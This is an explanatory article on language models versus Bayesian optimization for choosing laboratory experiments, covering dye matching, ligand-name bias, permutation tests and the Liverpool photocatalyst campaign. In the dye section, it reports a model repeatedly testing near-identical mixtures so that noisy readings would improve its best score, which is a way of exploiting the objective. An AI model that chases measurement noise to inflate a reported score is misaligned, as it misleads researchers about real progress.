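Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated problems. In one, the outcomes were measured conditions in a room, and the person in it was either an office worker in light clothing or an athlete in summer sports kit. The same conditions can suit one and not the other, so the measurements alone could not define the objective.

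Over eight rounds, the method generally found better results than Bayesian optimization that received the exact utilities of two outcomes per round, though its advantage shrank as the rounds went on. A single written message could help more than 8 to 16 exact ratings or pairwise choices, because a sentence such as "lighter is always better" applies to every experiment. The method worked better when the language model compared pairs of outcomes than when it rated each outcome from 0 to 1. When the language model chose the experiments itself, it often began well but then improved little.

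These tests used a second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in place of a person and gave it a written description of the true utility. In the main tests, the interpreter was also Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated person therefore had a fixed preference and described it in terms the interpreter probably understood well. A chemist might be vague, contradict an earlier comment or change their mind, so the advantage could be smaller in a real laboratory.

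The method also makes the objective less explicit. The agent on the flow reactor produced a formula of a few lines, whereas here the objective exists only as a fitted statistical model. A chemist could check whether they agree with the choices in some of the marked pairs, which may be easier than deciding whether an exponent should be 0.8. But the main tests used up to 64 pairs per round, and few people would check them all.

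### A fully written objective in the dye laboratory

Nobody left the objective to a model in the dye laboratory, which Qin and colleagues built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. They wrote it as an equation:

minimize ‖S(x) − y‖, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 250 and every xᵢ ≥ 0

Here x₁ to x₄ are the volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and water, in microlitres. S(x) is the list of measured absorbances at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres, and y is the corresponding list for the target. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

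The researchers counted a campaign as having matched its target when its readings fell within the plate reader's stated accuracy. For a target absorbance of 1.0, for example, a reading had to be within 0.025 at 400 nanometres and within 0.020 at the other two wavelengths. This test is separate from the equation, and the two can favour different methods.

| Target | Turn of first match: language model | Turn of first match: Bayesian optimization | Lowest error: language model | Lowest error: Bayesian optimization |
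|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 0.0030 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 0.0081 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 | 0.0100 | 0.0292 |

The language model matched all three targets sooner than Bayesian optimization did. On the second target, however, Bayesian optimization finished with half the language model's error, as measured by the equation both methods were supposed to minimize. Which method is better depends on whether the laboratory wants an acceptable mixture quickly or the closest one it can get in 48 turns.

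Each method had only one campaign per target, so a different set of random starting mixtures might have changed the results. The starting mixtures also explain part of the gap, because Bayesian optimization spent its first 12 turns on them, and by then the language model had matched two of the targets.

The equation explains why the model keeps repeating nearly identical mixtures. S(x) is the measured absorbance, including noise, so a lucky reading counts as an improvement. Suppose a mixture matches the target exactly at one wavelength, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.010. On average, a single reading will miss the target by about 0.008, but the best of ten will miss by about 0.001. Taking ten readings therefore improves the best score roughly sevenfold, even though the mixture is unchanged.

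The campaigns also ran for all 48 turns, even after a match. For the first target, the language model had a match by turn 10 and its best score by turn 20, then spent most of the remaining turns on near-repeats. For the third target, it ran simulations to find the best way to sample for lucky readings, but this did not lower its error. Repeated measurements are useful for estimating noise, and dye is cheap, but with an expensive catalyst the laboratory would do better to stop at the first match or score the average of several readings.

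The two best mixtures for the second target gave similar readings at the three wavelengths but looked different. This shows a larger gap between the equation and the aim of reproducing the target's absorbance spectrum. While working on this target, the language model, which had no information about what the variables stood for, concluded that x₁, the red dye, was unimportant. Red food dyes typically absorb most strongly at around 500 nanometres, between two of the filters, so the amount of red probably had little effect on the readings but a large effect on the colour. The model's conclusion was right for the objective it had, but that objective did not fully express what the researchers wanted.

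An explicit objective therefore does not necessarily capture what a scientist intends. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, also argue that the objectives scientists specify may be only "imperfect proxies" in ambitious research. In their system, language models study the results of a search, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring functions for the next search. Such a system would have had little reason to question the dye objective if it had only the three absorbance readings to study. Photographs of the wells showed the mismatch, but somebody would still have had to decide whether it mattered.

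## How names and background knowledge change the search

In the dye laboratory, the language model saw only numbered variables and readings, so it had to work from the data alone. Most planners also receive the names of the reagents and the reaction, and can use whatever they learned about them in training.

A standard Bayesian optimizer doesn't use the names of its options. With one-hot encoding, each entry in a list of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to a metal catalyst and tune its behaviour) becomes a row of eleven 0s and one 1. If a chemist renames the ligand X-Phos "ligand 1", its row stays the same, so the optimizer makes the same predictions and, given the same random numbers, chooses the same next experiment.

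Chemical descriptors are a partial exception because they bring information about the molecules into the search. But software computes them from a molecule's structure, so renaming the molecule still changes nothing, and the descriptors don't include what chemists have found it useful for. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) found that descriptors improved Bayesian optimization on one set of reactions, worsened it on two and made little difference on the others.

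A language model trained on many papers about palladium chemistry will associate "X-Phos" with high yields before the first experiment. The wording of a request therefore influences which experiments are run, even when the variables, bounds and objective stay the same, so it is part of the specification.

For example, the experiment card that Cissé and colleagues wrote for the Liverpool photocatalyst mentions "addition of dyes and surfactants and so on" among the ways to raise the hydrogen rate, although the best mixture from the robot's 2020 campaign contained neither. A Bayesian optimizer never receives that text, but it could lead a language model to suggest dyes and surfactants. The wording may have done no harm here, but a reviewer who checked only the parameter bounds would have missed it.

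### Full names, generic labels and a blind encoding

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what names contribute by running the same campaigns with three versions of the prompt. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) picked experiments from seven datasets of stored results, covering two palladium reactions, two proteins, short peptides, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts. Each campaign had ten batches of 3 to 10 experiments, and the researchers repeated each combination of model, dataset and prompt 15 times.

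For one of the palladium reactions, the best ligand is called CgMe-PPh. The three versions presented it like this:

| Version | What the model read about the ligand | What it read about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full names | "CgMe-PPh", with a short description of its size and electronic properties | A specific palladium reaction, with both partners identified |
| Generic labels | A label such as "ligand4", with the same description | A palladium reaction between two general types of partner |
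| Blind | The name of a vehicle, such as "Coupe" or "Minivan", with no description | An unknown function of several components |

All three versions allowed the same 1,728 experiments with the same yields, so a Bayesian optimizer with one-hot encoding would treat them alike.

Akke and colleagues scored each campaign by

(A − A_random) / (A_best − A_random),

where A is the area under a curve that tracks progress over the campaign, such as the best result so far. A_random is the area for random selection and A_best the area for the best statistical method on that dataset. A campaign no better than random scores 0, and one that equals the best statistical method scores 1.

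The estimated benefit of the background information was, on average, equivalent to about one extra batch of experiments, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the true benefit could be zero. With full names, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell materials and the peptides but did worse than it on the other datasets. No configuration clearly beat the average of the statistical methods across all seven datasets.

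Scores with generic labels were often close to those with full names. This suggests that the models relied mostly on the written descriptions, which both versions contained, and less on background knowledge of particular compounds.

Akke and colleagues had planned to include an eighth dataset, of 192 perovskites (crystals used in solar cells). When given full names, every model consistently proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before receiving any results. When generic labels replaced the names, this stopped completely and the models began to reason from the descriptions. The models had evidently memorized the answer, so the researchers left the dataset out of the main results.

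Hiding the names also removed some mistakes. With full names, GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its experiments, less often than the 8.3% expected from picking among 12 ligands at random. In the blind version, it chose CgMe-PPh 48.5% of the time, and its use of X-Phos fell from 63.3% to 12.3%. Qwen3.5 had a similar bias, choosing CgMe-PPh 12.7% of the time with its name and 33.9% without. The other three models showed no significant difference.

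X-Phos is a much better-known ligand than CgMe-PPh. A Google Scholar search for X-Phos with the word "palladium" returns 2,600 results, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh. In two public collections of training text, X-Phos appears 435 times and CgMe-PPh never appears. GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as a risky unknown that might be worth exploring, but then left it out. In a fifth of its campaigns, it never mentioned CgMe-PPh.

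A reviewer who saw CgMe-PPh in the parameter space would have correctly concluded that the campaign could try it. That conclusion was not very informative, because the compound's name made the campaign unlikely to try it.

Naming the protein had a smaller effect. One dataset concerned TrpB, part of the enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt identified the enzyme, the models put tryptophan into 6.5% of the positions in their first batch, compared with 4.8% when it did not. The reason given was often that tryptophan's ring would stack well against the enzyme's ring-shaped starting material. Tryptophan makes up only 0.2% of the positions in the best 1% of variants, although the chemistry sounds reasonable. Over the whole campaign, the difference between the prompts was no longer significant, so the results seem to have corrected some of the bias.

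These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the name, because the generic versions also described the reaction or enzyme in vaguer terms. Some of the effect may come from the rest of the text, which gives experimenters more reason to treat the whole prompt as part of the specification.

### How quickly the data replace the background knowledge

One might expect a model with strong background knowledge to cling to it. To check, Akke and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning before each batch and estimate how strongly the picker believed that each option belonged to the best experiment. They then fitted

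Δb = β₀ + β₁b,

where b is a belief and Δb is its change after the next batch. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, β₁ is zero, because a change that the reasoner could foresee would already be part of the belief. A positive β₁ means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger whatever the data, and a negative one means that the reasoner overreacts to new results. After correcting for errors in reading the beliefs, the researchers found overreaction in all five models and all three versions of the prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

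This seems inconsistent with GPT-5.4's repeated choice of X-Phos, but the models also tended to choose experiments close to ones they had already tried, which Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. A model that starts with a well-known ligand, gets decent yields and then makes small changes may never reach an obscure one. Background knowledge can therefore influence a whole campaign, even if the model soon gives more weight to the data, because that knowledge determines which data the model gets first.

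Telling the models to explore more did not noticeably change how widely they searched. Hiding the table of past results did change this, when the model could still consult a statistical tool fitted to those results. The model then chose less familiar experiments, but its scores did not clearly improve.

### The permuted-results test

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had reached a much harsher conclusion, that language models do not use experimental results at all. They tested an agent that looks for genes whose suppression changes a cell's behaviour in a particular way. In each of five rounds, the model named 128 genes, and the software returned their stored measurements and marked which were hits. In a second version, the software shuffled the results among the genes, so the model saw realistic numbers that carried no information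 about the genes beside them.

If the model had been learning from the results, shuffling them should have reduced the number of hits. The table sums the average hits over five datasets, out of 3,200 selections in total.

| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265.4 | 270.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 182.6 | 195.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139.0 | 150.0 |

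All three models did slightly better with shuffled results than with the true ones, so Claude's advantage over random selection, which gives 151.6 hits, apparently came from what it already knew about the genes. Qwen-2-7B did not beat random selection even with true results, so its background knowledge did not help either.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the other two models were small even by that year's standards. In the published abstract, Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to open-source models.

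Newer models do appear to use results. The best evidence comes from the blind campaigns of Akke and colleagues, where a model that ignored its results would have had almost no basis for choosing between a Coupe and a Minivan and would have scored about 0. In one set of blind runs with all five models, the 95% interval for the average score was 0.63 to 0.77. The dye campaigns are further evidence, since Claude Opus 5 matched three targets without knowing that the variables were dyes.

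Akke and colleagues suggest another reading of the earlier result. Shuffling changes the numbers but leaves the same genes in the prompt. A model that mainly picks candidates similar to those already listed would therefore search much the same way, even if it was sensitive to the data. This might explain Claude's scores, though it does not show that the older models learned anything useful from the numbers.

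A more recent permutation test was inconclusive. *FGSS-BO* (2026), which describes a form of Bayesian optimization based on a language model, shuffled past results only in the part of the method that builds and updates guidance for the search. Shuffling led to faster early progress but a slightly worse final result, though neither difference was distinguishable from zero in six pairs of runs. The parts that predict results and refine candidates still received the true results, so they could have compensated for the misleading guidance.

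### Evidence that background knowledge improves the search

The strongest results in favour of language models come from MacKnight and colleagues. They used six reaction datasets in which chemists had already measured the available combinations, and compared 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization. Each method ran 20 campaigns per dataset. The models received the real names of the reagents and the full list of options, so they chose from a specification written by people.

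The leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on all five datasets with a single objective. Their advantage was largest where fewer than 5% of the combinations gave good results. On two difficult reactions, the better models had a Cliff's delta above 0.5, where

δ = P(the model's campaign ends higher) − P(the Bayesian campaign ends higher).

If there are no ties, a delta of 0.5 means that the model wins three out of four randomly matched pairs of campaigns. On an easy dataset, even random selection usually came close to 100% conversion, so that comparison is not very informative.

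Memorization could explain some of this, as it did for the perovskites. But MacKnight and colleagues point out that the models still did well on a set of amide couplings published too recently to be likely training data. Amide coupling is among the most common reactions in drug research, so general knowledge of what tends to work would have been enough to do well on this set.

Akke and colleagues found a smaller benefit, probably in part because they set a harder test. They compared the models with statistical methods that earlier researchers had mostly tuned on the same data. They also chose reactions less studied than Suzuki coupling. The models seemed to have good background knowledge of Suzuki coupling, which was the reaction in two of the six datasets that MacKnight and colleagues used.

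The two groups also disagree about how widely the models search. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a campaign used the options for each variable, with

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of experiments with option i and n is the number of options. With four solvents, using each one equally gives H = 1, using two equally gives 0.5 and using only one gives 0. The models scored higher than Bayesian optimization, which suggests a broader search. Akke and colleagues instead measured how far each experiment was from earlier ones, and found that the models stayed unusually close. Both can be true. A model that changes one reagent at a time can work through every solvent without ever moving far from something it has tried.

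Cissé and colleagues tested a hybrid called BORA on their simulation of the Liverpool photocatalyst, in which the highest possible rate was 28.4 micromoles of hydrogen per hour. A language model proposes the first 50 experiments and explains the chemistry behind them. BORA then switches among ordinary Bayesian optimization, proposals from the language model, and the model's selection from the optimizer's candidates. The choice depends on the search's progress, the optimizer's uncertainty, and BORA's rating of the model's earlier suggestions.

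| Method | Average best rate after 25 experiments | Average best rate after 150 | Campaigns that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization alone | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| BORA with o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |

Bayesian optimization spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, most of which produced almost no hydrogen. The column for 25 experiments therefore compares a language model with random sampling, so the early gap is weaker evidence about optimizers than it looks. A sensible first batch is still useful, because a chemist starting a new campaign also has to choose between a language model's suggestions and random mixtures.

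The language model could also search the web, and in some campaigns it found the 2020 paper on this photocatalyst. The model could often extract rules from the paper, such as adding bases and avoiding dyes, though the paper did not directly give the best mixture. The original optimizer could not form a rule about dyes. A laboratory working on a new catalyst would have no such paper to find, so these results probably overstate the benefit for new chemistry.

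Cissé and colleagues also let the language model choose every experiment. In some settings it matched or beat the hybrid, and it did best when it chose one experiment at a time. The models sometimes recovered from deliberately misleading prompts. At least one failure was unrelated to chemistry. A hybrid campaign ended at a rate of 9.25, below the average for Bayesian optimization, after the model failed to format its starting experiments correctly.

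### Familiar and unfamiliar chemistry

Background knowledge helps most when many people have published on similar experiments and the best answer resembles what usually works. It is less useful when the literature is thin, and it can do harm when the best option is an exception. GPT-5.4 went wrong on the palladium reaction with CgMe-PPh because of its extensive background knowledge of the general class of reactions, in which X-Phos is usually a good choice, and not because the reaction was obscure.

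The Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalysed reaction, was the least familiar of the six that MacKnight and colleagues tested, and the only one where Bayesian optimization kept an advantage. Several models improved when the researchers added the full paper on the reaction to the prompt, and one then did better than Bayesian optimization. If that paper reported which conditions worked, though, the prompt contained part of the answer. The dataset also had two objectives and repeated measurements that sometimes differed, so unfamiliarity may not have been the only reason the models did worse on this reaction.

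Gupta and colleagues found a similar divide between genes and molecules. Genes have standard names, and biologists have written about many of them individually, while most possible molecules appear in no paper. In their own hybrid method, a language model names a few promising candidates and software tests the nearest untried neighbours of each. On one set of genes, the hybrid found 179 hits with Claude 4 Sonnet and 76 when random candidates replaced the model's suggestions, while a Gaussian process found 139. Knowledge of the genes therefore helped, even though the earlier test had found no sign of learning from results. On two of three sets of molecules, a simple statistical method still beat the hybrid.

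MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for well-studied reactions with many categorical options and few good combinations. They prefer Bayesian optimization for continuous variables or unfamiliar chemistry. This is a sensible starting point, but a chemist may not know in advance whether the best ligand is a well-known one.

A model's general skill in chemistry is a poor guide to how well it will choose experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, including 50 in which the model had to find good reaction conditions within a fixed budget. The model that ranked twelfth overall came first on those 50. Liu and colleagues scored them by

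(y − ȳ_rand) / (y_max − ȳ_rand),

where y is the best yield the model measured, y_max is the best available, and ȳ_rand is the best yield that random selection would find on average with the same budget. If random selection typically reaches 70% and the best available yield is 95%, a model that finds 90% scores 0.8. The test did not include the flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and 50 tasks is a fairly small number. Even so, a laboratory that chose its picker by overall rank would have passed over the best one.

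Some hybrids are designed to limit the damage from bad background knowledge. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the language model names a promising experiment or region and gives a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The software then raises the surrogate model's predictions there without reducing their uncertainty. For a single experiment whose prediction has a standard deviation of σ, the prediction rises by cσ, so the language model's suggestion has less effect where the laboratory already has good data. At a confidence of 0.5, a predicted yield of 48 rises to 52 if its standard deviation is 8, but only to 48.5 if its standard deviation is 1.

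In a laboratory test on battery electrolytes, this method reached 90% of the best observed value within 6 rounds, while the alternatives took more than 10. The researchers also proved that the harm from misleading advice is bounded, but only for a simplified version in which the advice stays the same throughout the campaign. In practice the model can change its advice every round, so a chemist who wants to know what influenced the search needs to keep each suggestion and its confidence alongside the measurements.

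## How far the next experiments can be predicted

The palladium campaigns with CgMe-PPh show that a campaign can allow an experiment that the picker is very unlikely to choose. Predicting a campaign therefore requires knowing both which experiments are possible and which of them the picker will choose. A safety officer mostly cares about the full range of possible experiments, while a chemist who has to order reagents for next week needs to know which ones are likely to be run.

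A parameter space only defines which experiments could be run. Predicting which will be run next requires knowing how the system that picks them works, and a Bayesian optimizer and a language model differ less in this respect than one might expect.

### Replaying a choice

A Bayesian optimizer's next choice follows from its code, its settings, the data so far and a random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. The seed matters because the starting experiments are often random and many programs search for the highest acquisition score from random starting points. Anyone with all four can repeat the calculation and should get the same experiment, apart from small numerical differences between computers. A laboratory that keeps only the variables, bounds and objective cannot do this, because a later version of the library may use a different kernel by default.

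Möller and colleagues' optimization service also stores the acquisition function, the score, the predicted result and its uncertainty for each suggestion. A chemist can then see whether the optimizer picked a mixture because it was predicted to perform well or because little was known about it.

Replaying a past choice is easier than forecasting a future one, because the future choice depends on results that nobody has yet. In the earlier example of expected improvement, the best yield so far was 50, and the optimizer picked candidate B over candidate A, which had a predicted yield of 52 and a standard deviation of 1. If B yields 40, the best yield is still 50 and A is probably next. If B yields 60, A would improve on that only if its yield were more than eight standard deviations above the prediction, so the optimizer will pick another candidate. The chemist can work through such cases before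 the robot starts by giving the optimizer made-up results and noting what it picks after each. This takes only computing time, but the number of cases grows quickly with every further step.

A language model draws each piece of its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on all the text before it, so the same request can produce a different batch of experiments each time. Once the model has answered, the chemist can read exactly which experiments come next, as with an optimizer. But nobody can rederive the answer from the specification and the data, and the only way to find out beforehand what the model is likely to propose is to run the request many times.

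*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) reports that the same prompt could lead to outcomes ranging from complete success to a silent error.

### The Liverpool experiment card

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (July 2026) measured this spread in a real campaign in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. They work in the Liverpool group that built the mobile robotic chemist. The task was again to release hydrogen from water under light. GPT-5.1 picked the mixtures, and a robot prepared and tested them in batches of 16.

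The model received an experiment card that combined both forms of specification. Its parameter space had 25 components, 13 of them liquids and 12 powders. Four of the liquids were suspensions of *nanoCOFs*, tiny particles of porous organic materials that absorb light. The other liquids included a platinum salt that helps the hydrogen form, three substances that give up electrons, the detergent SDS, an acid and a base. The list included triethanolamine, which the researchers had left out in 2020.

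The card allowed each liquid from 0 to 5 mL in steps of 0.25 mL, and each powder at zero or from 0.4 to 10 mg in steps of 0.2 mg. It also had written constraints:

- The liquids could not exceed 5 mL in total, or the powders 10 mg.
- At least one component had to absorb light.
- A mixture could contain at most ten components.
- It could not contain both the acid and the base.

The other part was prose that described two mechanisms by which a mixture might produce hydrogen, named some suitable ingredients, and stated the goal of finding the formulation with the highest yield. The prose did not change which mixtures were possible, but the model received it as input before every choice.

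The number of possible liquid mixtures is easy to count. The 5 mL in the vial consist of 20 portions of 0.25 mL, and water makes up whatever the 13 liquids leave over. Imagine the 20 portions in a row with 13 dividers among them. The portions before the first divider are the first liquid, those between the first and second dividers are the second liquid, and those after the last divider are water. There are 33 positions in the row, and choosing 13 of them for the dividers gives

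C(33, 13) = 573,166,440 mixtures.

The rule against mixing acid and base removes 206 million of these. Andrew Cooper, who leads the group, says in a University of Liverpool article that all chemists know acids and bases neutralize each other, but a Bayesian algorithm will suggest experiments to relearn this unless someone includes it as a rule. The limits on light absorbers and the number of components reduce the total to about 357 million, and adding the powders multiplies it many times over. A full campaign of 33 batches tests 528 vials, fewer than one for every 600,000 of the permitted liquid mixtures.

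A reader can tell for certain from the card what the campaign could never find. After finding that SDS helped, the researchers tried two similar detergents by hand in the best early mixture. With ammonium lauryl sulfate, the mixture averaged 108 micromoles of hydrogen per hour over five repeats, compared with 93 for SDS. The card did not list ammonium lauryl sulfate, so no picker could have proposed it.

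The card is a much poorer guide to what the campaign would try. It allowed up to 5 mL of either the first or the second of the four nanoCOFs, and up to 10 mg of vanadium oxide, one of the powders. Yeow and colleagues ran 912 experiments, including some that chemists chose. The second nanoCOF was in 790 of them, the first in only 20, and vanadium oxide in two.

### Sixty restarts

To see how much the model's choices varied, Yeow and colleagues restarted the campaign 20 times from each of three starting points and recorded the next batch each time. They kept the model, the card and the batch size the same. The first starting point had no results and no supporting documents. The second had no results but included ten files of papers and measurements. The third had those files and the results of the first 23 batches.

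| Starting point | Mean distance between restarts | Restarts that proposed SDS | Proposals with the main recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, no files | 0.28 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 320 |
| Batch 1, ten files | 0.18 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 320 |
| Batch 24, ten files and 23 batches of results | 0.07 | 20 of 20 | 200 of 320 |

The main recipe consists of one nanoCOF, ascorbic acid, the platinum salt and SDS, in any amounts.

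The researchers calculated the distances by averaging the 16 mixtures in each batch and measuring how far apart the averages were. Assuming the full range of each component counts as 1, two average mixtures would be 0.07 apart if they differed in only one liquid, by 0.35 mL. A difference of 1.4 mL would put them 0.28 apart.

The individual mixtures were also similar across restarts, which the averages alone could not show, since two batches can have the same average without a single mixture in common. In all three sets, mixtures from different restarts were only 6% to 15% further apart than mixtures within one batch. The restarts therefore seem to have been variations on a shared strategy, and the batches that the robot ran were typical of them.

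By batch 24, a chemist could have safely forecast that the next batch would contain the main recipe, probably in more than half the vials. The exact volumes and the mixtures that turned out best were harder to predict. The model's best later recipe combined two nanoCOFs, and only 3 of the 320 proposals at batch 24 had that set of ingredients. The chemists' best recipe used the fourth nanoCOF alone, and 2 of the proposals had its ingredients. The ingredients of the best mixture from the first 20 batches appeared in only 2 of the 320 opening proposals made with the files.

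This is partly to be expected in an adaptive search. If the opening batch reliably contained the best recipe, the laboratory would hardly need the rest of the campaign. But it limits how useful a forecast is, because the restarts predict routine experiments much better than unusual ones.

### Which paper the model found

Much of the difference in SDS can be explained from the reasoning logs. A 2024 paper on nanoCOFs describes materials and conditions very close to those in the Liverpool experiment. When given the ten files, the model identified this paper in every restart and stayed close to its methods. It justified adding SDS by citing the particles' electric charge and size, which the researchers had measured and included in the files.

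Without the files, the model searched the web and found the paper in only a quarter of the restarts. When it missed the paper, it tended to rely on work with bulk versions of these materials and tried to use far more of them. It proposed adding acid in 35% of the restarts without files, but only once with them. In half of the restarts without files, it found another paper reporting that SDS strongly reduced hydrogen production in a similar system, which would have made the model less likely to try SDS, even though it helped a great deal here.

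The researchers removed all ten files at once, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the 2024 paper from that of the measurements. It is still good evidence that supporting documents can determine whether an ingredient appears in the opening batch, because the parameter space and the prose on the card were identical in both sets of restarts.

The files also narrowed the search. The researchers calculated a diversity score that estimates how many distinct kinds of mixture a set of proposals covers. Across all 320 opening proposals, the score was 9.3 without the files and 5.8 with them. Whether a narrower search is better depends on the files. These contained a closely related paper and led the model towards SDS, but a set that included the unfavourable SDS paper could have made the restarts just as similar and the search worse.

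### A mistake that recurred

Some errors were easier to predict than the mixtures. The best platinum loading in the literature was at least 15% of the light absorber's weight. To compare a mixture with this figure, the model had to calculate how much platinum the mixture contained. The platinum came from a solution of a salt, H₂PtCl₆, and the model counted the salt's full weight as platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of it.

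One mixture in the first batch had 0.5 mL of the platinum solution and 0.25 mL of the second nanoCOF. At the listed concentrations, these contain 0.0036 mg of salt and 0.0207 mg of nanoCOF. The actual platinum loading is about 7%, but counting all of the salt's mass as platinum gives 17%, which is well above the target.

Every mixture therefore contained less platinum than the model had calculated. Yeow and colleagues class this as a major error because it affected the experiments that followed. In the restarts with the files, the model attempted the calculation in 35% of the opening batches and made the same mistake in most of those attempts, so the error was not bad luck. A second run would probably not have exposed it, because the two runs would often have agreed.

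The chemists' notes are also inexact. They list a loading of 15% for 1.5 mL of the platinum solution with 0.5 mL of the fourth nanoCOF, but the listed concentrations give roughly 10% to 12%. The percentages in the notes seem to fit the first nanoCOF, whose suspension was more dilute. The discrepancy mattered less because the chemists kept raising the platinum volume and measuring the results.

### Losing track of the results

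The campaign also changed in ways that nobody could have predicted from the card. In the first 20 batches, each vial spent an hour under the lamp. The researchers then saw split peaks in the instrument's output, which showed that the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure. The model received only the area of each peak, so it could not have detected the problem. The researchers shortened the exposure to 15 minutes and had the model use three batches to remeasure good mixtures. It then had ten batches, or 160 vials, to find the best mixture at the new exposure.

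With the shorter exposure, the model soon learned that more platinum helped. Its best mixture had 1.25 mL of the platinum solution, compared with 0.5 mL in the best one from the hour-long tests. A person with these results would have expected the next batches to stay near 1.25 mL or go higher. But in its summary of batch 29, the model went back to the old recipe with 0.5 mL, which affected the rest of the run. The researchers attribute the lapse to the limited amount of text the model could take in at once, combined with a failure of its data analysis tool.

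The researchers rolled the campaign back and repeated the last four batches with a new prompt. The model made the same mistake in batch 30, corrected it in the summary, and made it again for all of batch 33. Earlier, when the analysis tool failed, the model had proposed batch 13 as an exact copy of batch 12.

A Bayesian optimizer would not have left out results in this way, provided that its program passed on the right data, because its surrogate model uses every result in the table each time. The language model did not always use the results on file, so its next batch could not be reliably predicted from them.

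Even a correct forecast of the next choice would not always have matched the mixture in the vial. Of the study's 143 powder doses, 40 were off by at least 0.2 mg, a full step on the card. Only 13 of the 4,526 liquid doses were off by a full step or more. The model received both the intended and the dispensed amounts, so the robot's errors could also affect the model's later choices.

### The chemists' ten batches

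Four chemists took over from the same point, with the results of the model's first 23 batches and the same budget of 160 vials. The model did this part twice. Its first run includes the four repeated batches. During the second, the researchers monitored the model and restarted it after analysis failed in four batches. Afterwards, they made the best mixture from each campaign 15 times.

| | Chemists | Model, first run | Model, second run |
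|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of the best mixture (micromoles per hour) | 126 | 117 | 103 |
| Standard deviation over 15 repeats | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| Different mixtures among 160 vials | 88 | 75 | 64 |

The chemists' mixture was the most active on average and the most consistent. Its lead over the model's first run is fairly small, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to 19 micromoles per hour, calculated from the averages and standard deviations. Its lead over the second run is clear. The repeats measure only how reliable each mixture is, not how much the outcome would vary if other chemists, or the same model, ran the campaign again.

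The chemists' experiments were more diverse than the model's, even though the chemists deliberately repeated many of theirs. They tested most of their early mixtures three times and used the whole last batch to remeasure their top three. They also tried pairs of nanoCOFs, a different electron donor, larger amounts of powder and mixtures with no nanoCOF. About a third of the 89 hypotheses the model wrote over its 33 batches concerned repeating or confirming the main recipe.

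Some of the model's repetition came from its instructions. Its standing instructions were to check for noise and include repeat measurements, and Yeow and colleagues say this increased the cost by adding duplicates. But the prompt for the last ten batches was to look for substantial improvements and not to search too narrowly around the current best. So the wording of a prompt did not reliably predict how broad the search would be either.

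According to Möller and colleagues, the model needed about an hour of reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists. The chemists' figure may be too low because it is the sum of the entries in their time log, and many entries are meetings of two to four people. If each entry is the length of the meeting and everyone listed was there throughout, the total is about 87 person-hours. The model's hour excludes the time people spent finding its errors and restarting it.

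In one respect, the chemists' campaign was the most predictable of the three. Before they saw any of their own results, they wrote ten hypotheses and planned 96 vials, or six full batches, to test them. Anyone with that plan knew 60% of the campaign in advance, but the first results could not change the next five batches. A laboratory could also ask a language model for a fixed plan like this, and a reviewer would then have six batches to read at once instead of one.

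GPT-5.1 is no longer among the leading models, so its rate of memory lapses is a poor guide to a current planner's rate. The testing method should apply better to newer models, because they also sample their answers at random.

### What a laboratory can hold fixed

*Search results* are the easiest to hold constant. A laboratory can save the documents that a planner found and supply them again next time. In Liverpool, supplying files reduced the distance between restarts by about a third and stopped the model from missing the most relevant paper. But the saved documents may not be the right ones, and somebody has to choose them before the campaign, much as somebody has to choose the bounds of a parameter space.

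The *context* is everything the model receives before it answers, including the card, the instructions and the past results. The Liverpool software saved a complete copy of the campaign at every batch, which let the researchers restart it 20 times from the same point. They can also use such a copy to check whether a prompt or a missing file changed the model's choices. Saving copies could not stop the model from misreading the campaign's history. A short table of the best mixtures at the current exposure, placed at the top of every request, might have prevented the return to 0.5 mL of platinum solution, though nobody tested this.

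A provider can update or withdraw a model. To avoid unexpected changes, a laboratory can ask for a dated version where the provider offers one, or run a model on its own computers and keep the files. When Cissé and colleagues compared five models as optimizers on the same two benchmark problems, o3 did best, so a change of model can affect the results. The 60 restarts all used one version of GPT-5.1, so they don't show the effect of an update. Their proposals still differed, so keeping the model fixed is not enough to make the proposals predictable.

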